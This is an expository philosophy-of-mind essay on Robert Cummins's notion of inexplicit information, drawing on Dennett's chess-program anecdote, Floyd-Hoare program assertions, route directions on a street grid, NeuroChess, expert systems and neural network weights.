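# Information a system has without representing it: control structure, task domain and neural network weights

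## A chess program said to hold a belief it never represents

Inexplicit information is information that a system has but does not represent. The philosopher Robert Cummins introduced the term in *Inexplicit Information* (1986) with computer programs in mind, since what a program does often depends on facts and assumptions that are not recorded in its stored data. The idea is part of a long dispute in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science over whether a mind or machine must represent everything we credit it with knowing. Neural networks have renewed the dispute because much of what they do looks like using knowledge, though nobody wrote that knowledge into them.

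Cummins starts from an anecdote that another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, had published some years earlier. The designer of a chess-playing program had told Dennett, of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This is a beginner's mistake, because an opponent can attack the exposed queen with lesser pieces, moving them to useful squares while the queen's owner spends moves retreating. The remark was useful because, the designer said, one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program had many levels of representation, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early". Dennett thought the tendency emerged, in an unmysterious sense, from the computations that the engineers had built.

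Saying that someone thinks such-and-such attributes a propositional attitude to them, which is the philosophers' term for a belief, desire or hope directed at something a sentence could express. On a natural account, the attribution is true when the thinker has an inner item with that meaning. The designer's remark predicts the program's play well, but the program has no such item, so either the account is wrong or the remark is in some way loose.

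### Tokens, contents and run time

A token is a particular physical item, such as one ink mark or one pattern of charge in a memory chip. Its content is what it means. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, makes the same distinction between the "vehicle", a material thing, and the content it carries, and adds that almost any material can be a vehicle, including ink, sand, silicon and sound waves. The word "queen" printed in a book and the same word spoken aloud are two tokens with one content.

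A system explicitly represents a content when it has a token with that content and itself uses the token. Dennett's definition, quoted in Chandler (2000), *On Being Inexplicit*, requires a physically structured object in the functionally relevant place, a scheme of interpretation for its elements, and a mechanism that reads it. A computer with a chess manual taped inside its case does not represent the manual's contents, because nothing in the machine reads them. The definition does not require consciousness. Steiner points to people with damage to the visual cortex who deny seeing an object but can still respond to it; their brains probably represent the object explicitly, although the people themselves do not explicitly know it is there.

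Before he takes up the anecdote, Cummins uses these terms to clarify where to look for the relevant representations. He thinks they are the ones that exist in the system while it executes the program, whether the system builds them as it goes or keeps them in a data base. He thinks it would be a mistake to search the program, the text its author wrote, for a statement about queens, as Dennett's wording might suggest.

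He shows the difference with an imaginary program called CHESS, which has a rule that amounts to this: whenever circumstance C obtains, construct the goal DEPLOY THE CURRENTLY HIGHEST RATED PIECE. The rule does not mention the queen. But because of the way CHESS usually opens, C obtains early in most games, when the queen is the highest rated piece, so the system constructs the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN. That goal is not written in the program, but it is explicitly represented in the machine's memory during the opening.

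Cummins suspects that Dennett's real case was of this sort, since it is easy to write programs that do unintended things. If so, he says, the case is boring, because the system has an explicit goal and the designer's remark is close to the literal truth. To preserve the problem, he stipulates that CHESS never constructs or uses any representation with the content DEPLOY THE QUEEN.

A philosopher can simply stipulate that a chess program acts on something without representing it, but anyone who studies a real system has to show that this is so. The claim covers every state the machine passes through as it works, so reading its code cannot establish it.

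### Two readings of the remark

After setting aside the boring case, Cummins identifies two things the designer might mean. One is only that the machine plays *as if* its program explicitly set it the goal of bringing the queen out early. The other is that the system really does contain the information that the queen should come out early, in a sense relevant to explaining what it does, although no token has that content. He pursues the second because he finds it more interesting, and he assumes that Dennett meant it.

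The as-if reading commits the speaker to very little. Planets move as if they were working out their orbits from Kepler's laws, but no one supposes that they know the laws. As Chandler recounts, Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view that thinking is the manipulation of inner symbols, argued that planets do not believe Kepler's laws because no state representing the laws helps cause their motion. The second reading commits the speaker to a claim about what is inside the program. Two programs that bring the queen out equally often fit the same as-if description, but they may differ on the second reading. The tendency may come from the way moves are scored in one program and from the way opponents reply in the other, in which case changing the scoring would remove the tendency only in the first.

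Dennett may not recognise the choice. Cummins suggests in a note that Dennett may be an instrumentalist about goals, someone who uses talk of goals to predict behaviour and does not take it to describe anything further inside the system. On Dennett's "intentional systems theory", we should treat a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever this lets us predict it. Cummins agrees that such descriptions are common and useful, even when the system does not represent those beliefs and desires. But he objects that the theory lets us give them without asking how they relate to what the system does represent, or what fixes their content.

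Fodor's position rules out the second reading. He held that intentional causation requires explicit representation, so a belief or goal can cause behaviour only if the system has a token of its content. As Chandler explains, he accepted that we often ascribe beliefs where there is no token, but he considered these cases derivative, much as people once called many impure liquids "water" before chemists identified the substance in them that quenches thirst. On his view, such an ascription may describe a system but cannot explain what it does. Cummins and Fodor therefore disagree on one point, whether content that no token carries can explain behaviour.

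The designer said "thinks", but Chandler would rather say that the program *wants* its queen out, a tacit desire, because having the queen out early is a function of the program's behaviour. This proposal fits organisms better than it fits a chess program. Natural selection gave a predatory fungus its trap for catching worms, so it is fairly reasonable to say that the fungus wants the worm. In the versions of CHESS that Cummins mostly discusses, however, early deployment of the queen is an accident that works against the designers' aims, and it is hard to see how such an accident could be the program's function.

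### Information that may be false

"Information" has a technical sense in this literature, due mainly to the philosopher Fred Dretske, and Cummins knowingly departs from it. For Dretske, a state carries the information that *p* only if *p* is the case. This rests on the idea of a lawlike connection. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer 2016) quotes a summary in which a state *s* carries information about a property *F* when instances of *F* reliably cause tokens of *s*. Fire reliably causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire.

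Smoke does not represent fire, however, because Dretske also requires a representation to have the *function* of carrying the information, which it may owe to evolution, learning or design. This condition allows representations to be false. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel there is, so a gauge stuck at "full" over an empty tank misrepresents the tank. It does not carry the information that the tank is full, because on Dretske's account a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so.

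Cummins allows a system to have false information without representing it, although he sees "much merit" in Dretske's usage, on which information must be true. Bringing the queen out early is bad advice, so on Dretske's usage no program could have the information that it should do so, however the program was built. Cummins has qualms about the words "information" and "inexplicit". He says "untokened" would be more exact than "inexplicit" but doesn't sound right.

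Cummins does without the lawlike connection that Dretske used to identify a state's content. He therefore needs another way to settle why the content in CHESS is "the queen should be deployed early" and not, say, "the strongest piece should be deployed early" or "the knights need the queen's protection", each of which might fit the same games. He appeals to the order of the program's steps, the environment it works in, and the rules it executes, and he grants that the details need to be spelled out.

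### Dennett's pocket calculator

By then Dennett had made his own classification in a 1982 essay, "Styles of Mental Representation". It has three terms, one of which looks like a term of Cummins's but means something different, so the two vocabularies are easy to confuse.

The definition above describes explicit representation. For Dennett, a system *implicitly* represents whatever follows logically from what it represents explicitly. Spitzer gives the example of a system that explicitly represents "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" and so implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if Eeyore's ears have never come up. A system may not be able to derive everything that follows from what it explicitly represents, so Dennett calls what it could derive "potentially explicit".

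Dennett explained *tacit* representation with an example instead of a definition. In his example, a pocket calculator represents the truths of arithmetic tacitly. When someone presses 2 + 2, it shows 4, and it explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results. Engineers wired its circuits to conform to arithmetic, so it gets the answer without looking up a rule that says 2 + 2 = 4 or deducing it from stored axioms. Spitzer observes that if a calculator found each sum in a stored table, the entries would be explicit representations, because they would be tokens that the device uses. She takes a tacit representation to be whatever in a system's make-up gives it a disposition, here the disposition to answer sums correctly. In a passage that Chandler cites, Dennett conceded that he had given the term only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning that he had pointed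 at some cases.

Cummins's inexplicit information is close to what Dennett calls tacit and has little to do with what Dennett calls implicit. Dennett's implicit information, like that about Eeyore's ears, follows from premises in memory. Cummins insists that the information that interests him need not follow from anything in memory, even where his own label for it contains the word "implicit". Dennett counts the tacit as a style of representation, whereas Cummins speaks of information that the system does *not* represent, although he slips once in his conclusion and writes "inexplicit representation".

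Spitzer defends Dennett by arguing that tacit representations count as representations because they meet both of Dretske's conditions: the calculator's circuitry carries information about how to do arithmetic, in what she admits is a vague everyday sense of "information", and by design it has the function of doing so. This is persuasive for the calculator. But if the chess program brings its queen out early only as a side effect, no part of it has the function of carrying the advice to do so. Spitzer's test therefore includes the calculator but excludes this kind of chess program, which is the case Cummins wanted to understand.

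### Weights and activations

A neural network is a calculator of a sort, except that no engineer worked out its wiring. It consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The multipliers *w*, together with the constant *b*, are the network's weights. The output *a* is the unit's activation, which other units then take as input. The architecture is the plan of the whole: how many units there are, which feeds which, and what *f* is. People choose the architecture. Training sets the weights: a procedure runs the network on a great many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, over and over.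 After training the weights stay fixed while people use the network, and the activations come out afresh for each input. A large language model is a network of this kind, with billions of weights, trained to predict how a text continues. (Its engineers use "token" for the word or piece of a word that the model handles at each step, which has nothing to do with the philosophers' token.)

In 1988, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a neural network that answered questions about electrical circuits in accordance with Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) without containing the formula. Chandler treats this case as similar to the calculator. But a network trained on a limited set of examples will only roughly conform to the law, so he asks why we should credit it with Ohm's law rather than the slightly wrong rule it follows. His answer is that the network has the function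 of conforming to the law. However, only the slightly wrong rule predicts the network's mistakes.

Most writers on the subject have wanted to deny that a neural network's weights represent anything explicitly. Chandler reports the view that the network can neither judge the information in its connections true or false nor use it in further reasoning, so it is not information *for* the system. Steiner adds that the same connections store many pieces of knowledge at once, so no piece has a physical item to itself. But he also notes that weights would count as explicit on some definitions. They might well qualify under the proposal by the psychologists Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner that a content is explicit whenever some internal state has the function of indicating it.

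Cummins's restriction to run time leaves open whether a fact in a network's weights is represented. It allows representations to be tokens that the running system constructs, for which activations are the obvious candidates, or items that the system keeps in a database. A fact in the weights is a stored representation if the weights are like a database that the network consults, but inexplicit information if they are like the program that it runs.

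*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* applies Dennett's distinction to neural networks. It was written in a personal capacity in 2024 by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team who studies the inner workings of language models. The researcher accepts that there is good evidence that networks represent many things explicitly, as directions in the space of their activations. For example, a particular combination of units becomes active when the text is in Arabic. But the researcher doubts that networks represent everything they know in this way, and gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a trained network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep came out better for A. The choice must register somewhere in the machine, but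 there may be no place in it that represents the reasons.

This shows that a strong player can act on reasons it nowhere represents. It shows less about neural networks, because engineers wrote AlphaZero's search procedure by hand and placed it outside the network. The researcher would be surprised to find a literal search of that kind in a language model's weights. Experiments are needed to determine how much of what a trained network can do depends on information that none of its activations represent. Whether such information could amount to belief is a philosophical question. Cummins denied that it did in his chess program, but his reasons may not apply to a system that learned what it knows.

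## Analysis of programs: information in the order of steps and in the surroundings

Cummins's simplest example of information that a system has without representing it is a program that looks for faults in electrical circuits. The program tests the capacitors, the components that store charge, only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction CHECK THE CAPACITORS, it has the information that the power supply is working, since it could not have reached that instruction otherwise. Yet its memory may hold nothing that means "the power supply is OK". Cummins calls this kind of information control-implicit, because the system has it by having reached a certain step in the flow of control, the order in which a machine carries out its instructions.

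The program's results depend on the information that the power supply is sound. If the program tests a capacitor by reading the voltage across it and reports a fault when there is none, a dead power supply would make it report faults in good parts, because every capacitor would read zero. A cautious programmer could make the program write SUPPLY SOUND in its memory and check the note before each test, but the note would add nothing, because the program reaches these tests only after finding the supply sound. Cummins thinks almost every program has information of this kind and that programmers rely on it all the time.

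### What holds on every run

Programmers make this idea precise with assertions, which are true-or-false claims about a program's variables. According to *Floyd-Hoare Logic*, a set of University of Washington course notes, an assertion holds at a point in a program if it is true on all executions that reach that point. The notes give the example of a routine that returns the absolute value of a number *n*. If *n* is below zero, the routine replaces it with −*n*; otherwise it leaves *n* alone. After this step, *n* ≥ 0 holds whichever branch the machine took, but the memory contains only a number, such as 7, and nothing that means "*n* is at least zero".

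"All executions" includes the ones nobody has tried. In a language such as Java, an ordinary integer ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest integer has no positive counterpart, and negating it returns the same negative number. The assertion is false on that one input, so strictly it does not hold in such a language, although a programmer could use the routine for years without finding out.

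Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, showed how to prove assertions about a program without running it on every input. He drew the program as a flowchart and attached a proposition to each arrow. One then proves, for each command separately, that if control enters along an arrow whose proposition is true, it can leave only along an arrow whose proposition is then true. By induction on the number of commands executed, if the proposition on the first arrow is true when the program starts, the proposition on every arrow the program later follows is true when the program reaches it. In the fault-diagnosis program, the arrow into the capacitor step would carry the proposition "the supply has passed its test".

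That proposition is explicit on Floyd's flowchart, where the person doing the proof reads it but the machine never does. Some languages let programmers write assertions into the program itself. Ardis (2005), in *Invariant Assertions for Program Proofs*, mentions that C has a special construct for including and checking them. A programmer who uses it makes the machine test the condition again each time control reaches the assertion.

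### When the check can err

The proposition on the arrow says that the supply has passed its test, which is weaker than saying that the supply is sound. The two come to the same thing only if the test is perfect. Suppose it is not. Of all the supplies that the program meets, 90% are sound. The test passes a sound supply 99% of the time, and it also passes a faulty one 5% of the time. The chance that the supply is sound, given that control has reached the capacitor step, is then

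P(sound | passed) = (0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.891 / 0.896 ≈ 0.994

One supply in ten is faulty before testing, but only about one in 180 is faulty on the runs that reach the capacitors. In Cummins's usage, the program has false information when it reaches the capacitors with a faulty supply. Cummins also borrows Dretske's phrase and says that the program's state "carries the information" that the supply is OK, but this is right only if the test is perfect. A state that sometimes occurs with a faulty supply arguably lacks the lawlike connection that Dretske requires, even on runs where the supply is sound.

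The figure of 0.994 also depends on the program's surroundings. In a workshop where half of the supplies are faulty, the supply is sound only about 95% of the time when the same program, with the same test, reaches the capacitor step. Cummins says that, apart from a few degenerate cases, the information we credit to a system is always partly in its environment, which holds even for his own example of control-implicit information.

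### A second route to the same step

Now suppose another programmer edits the program a year later. Technicians have complained that they must repeat the whole diagnosis after replacing a capacitor, so the programmer adds a menu option, RETEST, which sends control straight to CHECK THE CAPACITORS. The edit does not change the capacitor step.

By Floyd's rule for merging routes, if one route guarantees *P*₁ and the other guarantees *P*₂, only "*P*₁ or *P*₂" is guaranteed after they merge. Before the edit, arrival at the capacitor step guaranteed that the supply had passed its test. Now it guarantees only that the supply has passed its test or that a technician chose RETEST. If one visit in five comes by the new route, and the supplies on those visits are sound 90% of the time, then the supply is faulty on about 2.4% of all visits to the step, or one in 41, compared with one in 180 before the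 edit. On the visits with a faulty supply, the program rejects good capacitors.

After the edit, what the program's routes guarantee is still true, only weaker. The false information lies in what the capacitor step needs. The University of Washington notes describe two ways to reason about a program. Forward reasoning finds the strongest assertion that the earlier steps establish, and backward reasoning finds the weakest condition that must hold beforehand for a later step to give the right result. Backward reasoning from the capacitor test gives "the supply is sound" both before and after the edit. As long as the routes into the step guarantee that condition, the program has true information. When they no longer do, the program still works in a way that is right only if the supply is sound, so on some runs the information is false. Cummins does not separate what the routes guarantee from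 what the step needs, but he has to if control-implicit information can be false.

*Parse, don't validate*, a 2019 essay by the programmer Alexis King, describes the same kind of bug in ordinary software. One function reads a list of folders from a program's settings and checks that the list is not empty. Another function later takes the first folder from the list. The programming language, Haskell, requires the programmer to handle an empty list, so the programmer writes an error message saying that this should never happen because the program has already checked. If somebody later removes the check, the supposedly impossible error becomes, in King's words, "not only possible, but probable".

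King's remedy is to have the first function check the list and return it in a new form, as a first item plus a remainder that may be empty. The second function accepts only lists in that form. If somebody deletes the check, the compiler, the software that translates the program for the machine, rejects the program before anyone can run it.

This makes the information explicit only for the compiler. The running program holds a folder and some further folders, and no token in it means "this list is not empty". This case shows why Cummins insists on looking at what exists at run time. A note in memory that reads SUPPLY SOUND would be explicit in his sense, but it could also be false, for instance if the supply failed after the program wrote the note. Similarly, King warns against storing the same data in several places because the copies can come to differ.

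### Directions to a house

A system's success can depend on information that the order of its steps does not carry. Cummins imagines writing a program for getting from your house to his, made up of left turns, right turns and things to count. In some sense the program represents him as living in a certain place, but it does not contain the statement "Cummins lives at location L", and people can follow it without forming that thought. He calls such information domain-implicit, because the program carries it only together with the place where people use it.

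A small map shows how this works. Take a town whose streets form a regular grid, with a crossing at every point whose coordinates are whole numbers, the first counting blocks east and the second blocks north. A visitor lives at (0, 0) and sets out heading north. The directions are: turn right at the second crossing, turn left at the third crossing after that, and stop at the next one. The visitor walks up to (0, 2), east to (3, 2) and north to (3, 3), where Cummins lives. The same directions lead elsewhere if something outside them changes:

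| Start | First heading | Streets | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | north | original grid | (3, 3) |
| (1, 0) | north | original grid | (4, 3) |
| (0, 0) | east | original grid | (3, −3) |
| (0, 0) | north | one short street added | (3, 2.5) |

In the last row, the town has opened a short east-west street halfway between two of the old ones. It crosses the visitor's path at (3, 2.5), so the visitor reaches the "next" crossing half a block early and stops at the wrong house.

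The address does not follow from the directions and the starting point, though Cummins warns that it is easy to suppose it must. In the first and last rows, the start, the heading and the directions are the same but the visitor ends up in different places, so the address cannot be validly inferred from those facts without the street plan.

He makes the point more sharply with a second set of directions, to the house of someone called Paul, which say to turn right at the third crossing and stop at the third crossing after that. On the original grid they lead to (3, 3), so Paul and Cummins live in the same place. After the town adds the short street, Paul's directions still lead to (3, 3), but Cummins's lead to (3, 2.5). Someone who has both sets of directions but no map cannot tell even whether the two men share a house. The only way to find out is to follow the directions, either in the streets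 or on a sufficiently detailed map.

The directions can still be wrong. Cummins says that if you follow them and end up at the bus depot, you have every right to complain that he gave you the wrong information. The visitor who set out from (1, 0) cannot fairly complain, because the directions were not for a journey from there. After the town adds the street, the complaint is fair, because the directions are still meant for this journey in this town and they no longer work. So to call directions true or false, we need to know what journey they are for. Here their writer determines that, but Cummins does not say what would determine it for a system that nobody designed for the purpose in question.

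Domain-implicit information can also be reliable but imperfect, like the check of the power supply. Cummins imagines using parked cars as landmarks in directions for a visitor. Most of his neighbours are home by half past six and park in front of their houses, and the visitor seldom sets out before seven, so the directions usually work, but on some evenings the visitor ends up at the bus depot or the deli.

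Measuring instruments depend on their surroundings in the same way. Israel and Perry (1991), in *Information and Architecture*, give the example of a doctor's office where the staff always shake thermometers down after use and store them in a cool place. An old-style mercury thermometer keeps showing the highest temperature it has reached until somebody shakes it down, so a reading of 39 degrees tells the doctor about *this* patient only because of the office routine. Israel and Perry distinguish information that depends on constraints alone from "incremental" information, which depends on connecting facts as well. Roughly, it is a constraint that mercury expands with heat, and a connecting fact that the staff shook down this thermometer. For the directions, the connecting facts are the starting point and the street plan.

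Spitzer discusses an example from animals, the philosopher Andy Clark's account of how a female cricket finds a male by his song, which draws on research by Barbara Webb. The tube that carries sound to her ears is built to transmit songs at her species' frequency, and each burst of the song makes her turn and move towards it once. Because the song repeats, she can correct her course as she goes. She does not need to recognise the song, work out where it is coming from, plan a route or have a model of her surroundings. Spitzer counts the cricket's bodily make-up as a tacit representation of how to find a mate. In Cummins's terms, some of the information is outside the cricket, because her mechanism relies on the fact that, where she lives, whatever makes that sound is usually a male cricket.

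### Two explanations of an early queen

Either kind of information can explain why the chess program brings its queen out early without any goal of doing so. In the control-implicit version, Cummins supposes that the program considers its pieces in order of value, lowest first, and considers a more valuable piece only if it finds no acceptable move with a lesser one. He says this would be a very bad way to build a chess program. This order can bring the queen out early, though it looks like a safeguard against that, because the programmers designed the routine that scores moves mainly for the middle and end of the game, where aggressive moves deserve a high score. Aggressive moves are hard to make in the opening, so the program finds no acceptable move with its lesser pieces and turns to the queen.

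Suppose a move needs 10 points to be acceptable. In the opening, the best pawn move scores 4, the best knight move 6 and the best bishop move 7, and the rooks cannot move, so control passes to the queen. Later in the game, if no lesser piece reached 10 points, that would be a fair sign that the position called for the queen, but in the opening it only shows that the game has just begun. Cummins says that passing control to the queen amounts to assuming that the other moves are not aggressive enough, and that the program makes this assumption much too early.

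In the domain-implicit version, the scoring is sound, but the program's tactics for taking early control of the centre are weak. Good opponents frustrate them, and very good opponents use the resulting position to threaten the program's knights until only a queen move can protect them. The opponents' play corresponds to the street plan. It changes from game to game, but because the program always opens in much the same way, good opponents' replies are similar too.

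A record of games against strong players would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the queen comes out early. Playing the unaltered program against someone who makes no threats, and only moves a knight out and back for the first ten moves, would distinguish them. If the cause is the scoring, the queen still comes out, since the program's own opening moves score no better against a passive opponent. If the cause is the opponents' play, the queen stays on its starting square.

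Changing the program's scoring would distinguish the two explanations less clearly. Even when an opponent has forced the queen out, the program moves it because a queen move scored best, so some changes to the scoring would keep the queen at home whichever explanation is right. Both explanations can also be partly right, and Cummins suggests only that early queen deployment could be "at least partly" control-implicit.

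Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* describes a real program with this habit. NeuroChess, from the mid-1990s, learned to evaluate positions from the final results of games. In the game printed in the paper, it moved its queen to the centre of the board within its first three moves, and Thrun calls its openings "incredibly poor". Its opponent, the publicly available program GNU-Chess, did not draw the queen out, at least in this game. NeuroChess moved a pawn, GNU-Chess brought out a knight that threatened nothing, and NeuroChess then moved its queen. The knight attacked the queen only after that, and the queen then moved to the centre.

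Thrun traces the habit to the games from which the program learned. The program trained on a mix of positions from a large database of grandmaster games and from games it played against itself. In the version that played the printed game, about 90% of the training positions came from experts. When a grandmaster moves a queen to the centre, it is usually safe there, and in the database a central queen correlates with winning. The program learned from this correlation to give a high score to any position with a central queen, including positions where a grandmaster would never have put it there.

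This explanation differs from both of Cummins's. The fault is in the scoring, as in his control-implicit version, but the order in which the program considers its moves plays no part, and the score reflects a real pattern in the games of much better players. Thrun reports in a footnote that the effect disappears when the program trains on more games against itself, although that makes training far slower. He gives no figures, so it is unclear how much self-play it took. Still, this is the right sort of evidence, because Thrun changed one suspected cause and the habit went away, which nobody could have learned from watching the games.

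### Is this information too cheap?

Every effect carries information about its causes, as smoke does about fire. If that is enough for a system to have information, every system has an enormous amount of it. When the fault-diagnosis program reaches the capacitor step, this shows that the supply passed its test, that somebody switched the machine on and that a programmer finished writing the program. The information also includes endless logical consequences. As the University of Washington notes point out, wherever *n* ≥ 0 holds, so do *n* ≥ −1, *n* ≥ −2 and so on. According to this objection, saying that a program has information it does not represent tells us almost nothing about the program.

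Cummins answers this in passing when he says he is interested in information that is in the system "in some sense relevant to the explanation of its performance". The information that the supply is sound meets this condition, because it explains why the program's verdicts on capacitors are usually right and predicts when they will be wrong. The fact that the program finishes explains why it gives any verdicts, but does not help to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. The condition also rules out the endless weaker assertions. If the next step takes the square root of *n*, for example, it works because *n* is at least zero, and the fact that *n* is at least −1 does not explain this.

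This demand is usefully looser than Dretske's requirement of a *function*, because it also covers information that nobody designed the program to carry. For example, the capacitors might need one second to charge after the power comes on, while the power supply test happens to take two. The capacitors have then had time to charge when the program reaches the capacitor step, though nobody planned or noticed this. If somebody later installs a supply test that takes half a second, the program will begin to report good capacitors as faulty. The old order of steps carried the information that the capacitors were charged, and the program's success depended on it.

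The program tests the capacitors because the previous instruction sent control there. A sceptic can reply that this mechanism explains everything and that talk of information is only commentary, but the mechanism alone doesn't explain why the result is right. To explain that, we have to mention the supply. The verdicts would still be right if we replaced the supply test with a quite different one, or if a technician tested the supply by hand before switching the program on, because the supply would still be sound whenever control reached the capacitors.

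The sceptic has a better reply: the *supply* explains the success, so we need not say that the program has information about it. I think the original program's success is no accident, because the order of steps connects it to the supply. In a workshop where every supply happened to be sound, a program with no supply test would do just as well, but the workshop would then explain the success and the information would be domain-implicit.

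This makes it harder to say where domain-implicit information stops. A pocket calculator works only if it is not in a hot oven, but it seems silly to say that it has the information that it is not in one. Cummins's demand does not clearly exclude this. Perhaps the best we can say is that explanations answer particular questions. If someone asks why a calculator worked in the office but failed in a hot oven, the temperature is part of the answer. Otherwise we have no reason to mention it. If so, the information that a system has without representing it depends on which question we are asking about what the system does.

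The early queen example meets the same demand less well. In the control-implicit version, the premature assumption that the other moves are not aggressive enough explains the program's play, and "the queen should come out early" summarizes the result. In the domain-implicit version, Cummins agrees that the designer's remark is misleading, since neither the program nor its programmer thinks that the queen should come out early. He says that if anyone has that goal, it is the opponent. Yet he maintains that the flaw is in the program in just the way that the location of his house is in the directions to it.

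The comparison does not quite work, because the directions were meant to get a visitor to that house, while the tactics were meant to control the centre, not to bring out the queen. If the tactics carry information as directions do, it should be something like "this is how to control the centre", which is true against weak opponents and false against good ones. That would explain why the program loses control of the centre. The early queen would be one of the consequences, much as a visitor with bad directions may end up at the bus depot, though the directions were never about the depot.

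## Analysis of programs: rules carried out but not represented

Cummins also finds information in the content of a program's individual instructions. In the fault-diagnosis program, by contrast, the information that the power supply was sound came from the order of two steps. Cummins argues that a system can carry out a rule without representing it, even though we can state the rule in a sentence and need it to explain what the system does.

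His example is FIXIT, an imaginary expert system that diagnoses faults in household appliances. An expert system is a program meant to match a human expert in a narrow field. Programmers write such systems as sets of *productions*, rules of the form IF C THEN A. The system keeps the facts of the current case in a working memory and performs A whenever something there matches C. In the simplest designs, the rules have no order, and a small routine decides what happens when several match at once.

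### The expert's rule and the novice's belief

FIXIT would probably have a rule like this:

(R) If the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in.

Most of us, Cummins says, have no such rule. We have the goal of starting the appliance, and a belief:

(B) If the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start.

(B) describes appliances but not what to do with them, so someone whose toaster won't start has to reason from (B) to an action. The goal is a working toaster. By (B), the toaster can work only if it is plugged in, so finding out whether it is plugged in becomes a subgoal. Working back like this from a goal to the steps that would achieve it is called means-ends analysis. A system with (R) does not need it, because a toaster that won't start matches the first half of the rule and the second half gives the action.

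Cummins therefore expects a system that works from (B) to be slower than one that works from (R), and to make different sorts of errors. He does not say which errors, but the steps suggest some. A reasoner with (B) may not think of it at the right moment, or may conclude that the dead toaster *must* be unplugged, which does not follow. A system with (R) makes neither mistake, but it will ask about the plug even when a light on the toaster shows that it has power. It can also get stuck, because if the toaster is plugged in and still doesn't start, (R) applies again and FIXIT would go on checking the plug forever. In a note, Cummins prevents this by making the rule apply only if the system has not yet written PLUG CHECKED in its memory.

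(B) is also more flexible, though Cummins does not put it that way. Someone who wants to clean a food mixer safely can use (B) to work out how to keep it from starting. (R) is no help here because it applies only to appliances that fail to start. Someone who hears the mixer running can also infer from (B) that it is plugged in.

The usual view, according to Cummins, was that (R) and (B) are the same knowledge in two forms. He thinks they are different knowledge, since a system with (R) knows what to do and a system with (B) has to figure it out. Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that 40% of appliances that won't start are unplugged and the other 60% have a burnt-out motor. Looking at the plug takes five seconds and examining the motor takes half an hour. A repairer who starts with the plug needs on average

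5 + 0.6 × 1,800 = 1,085 seconds,

or about 18 minutes, to reach the fault. One who starts with the motor needs

1,800 + 0.4 × 5 = 1,802 seconds,

or about 30 minutes. (B) does not favour the plug over the motor, because a burnt-out motor stops an appliance just as surely as a missing connection does. The expert's rule favours the plug, which is good advice because of two facts that neither (R) nor (B) states: unplugged appliances are common and plugs are quick to check.

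So even a system that has (R) in its memory can lack any representation of the reasons for it. One example is MYCIN, an early expert system for medical diagnosis. The computer scientist Clancey describes an attempt to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a second program, GUIDON. The rules had made MYCIN a successful problem solver, and because they came from human experts, students should in theory have been able to understand them. But MYCIN did not explicitly represent how the experts approached a diagnosis or understood the rules, so GUIDON could not justify the rules to students.

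### Having a rule and carrying it out

FIXIT could "have" (R) as an item in its memory, which it can consult like other facts, or as an instruction in the program it executes. Cummins remarks that the literature on expert systems mostly ignored this difference because it matters only if we want a system to be able to alter its own productions. A system can alter rules in its memory, but it only executes its instructions.

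He goes back to the chess program to show what follows. Suppose that CHESS contains this instruction:

IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN.

The programmer who wrote this certainly believed that the queen should come out early. CHESS acts on the instruction but, Cummins claims, does not represent it. Another instruction he gives tells CHESS to update the current position whenever the opponent has moved. When CHESS executes that one, it creates and stores a representation of the board. It can then use the position as a premise in working out its next move and, if it is a program that learns, check such representations against the evidence. Cummins denies that CHESS believes its rule about the queen because it can't use the rule as a premise or check it against the evidence.

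He compares CHESS to a rubber band. A rubber band "executes" the rule IF PULLED THEN STRETCH, and represents that rule only in a degenerate sense. In the same way, for CHESS to execute its rule is just for it to be disposed to bring out its queen early.

Unlike a rubber band, which does not need to represent that someone is pulling it, CHESS has a disposition that depends on its representations. Its rule applies early in the game, and CHESS has to represent that it is early before the rule can take effect. This difference matters because, if executing a rule were only having a disposition, everything that obeys a law of nature would execute rules, including the planets as they follow their orbits. The rule that connects CHESS's representations to its moves is still not one of those representations.

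*Does the Eye Know Calculus?* asks whether skills of this kind involve knowledge. To stay upright, a cyclist must steer so that the curvature of the path is proportional to the angle of lean divided by the square of the speed. Few cyclists could state this rule, although they all conform to it. The essay asks whether they are like a falling stone, like a soap bubble used as a computer, or like a cook who follows a recipe without being conscious of it. A soap bubble settles into the shape with the least surface for the air it holds, so a person could use it to solve a geometrical problem, but it contains no instructions. The cook's recipe is stored somewhere in the cook. Cummins claims that CHESS does not have its rule in the way the cook has the recipe. The obvious difficulty is that most chess programs run on computers that do store instructions.

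### Who reads the program?

A programmer usually saves a chess program as a file on a disk. A second program, an interpreter, reads the file and carries out its instructions. So the rule about the queen is written down inside the machine after all, and the machine uses it.

Cummins replies that the file is a representation for the interpreter, not for CHESS. The interpreter uses the file as a data base, while CHESS uses its record of the position and has no access to the file. In his words, "CHESS doesn't represent its program, it executes it". CHESS can do this only because a different system, the interpreter, represents the program. If engineers instead built the rules of CHESS into a circuit, the program would be merely "embodied" and nothing would represent it.

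In *Can computers carry content 'inexplicitly'?* (1994), the philosopher Paul Skokowski rejects this reply. He finds Cummins's approach intriguing but argues that the chess-playing device cannot exist as Cummins imagines it. A computer turns a file of rules into a working chess player by interpreting and implementing the rules, and Skokowski argues that these processes produce explicit representations of the content Cummins calls inexplicit. He concludes that executing a rule is not grounds for attributing inexplicit content to a computer.

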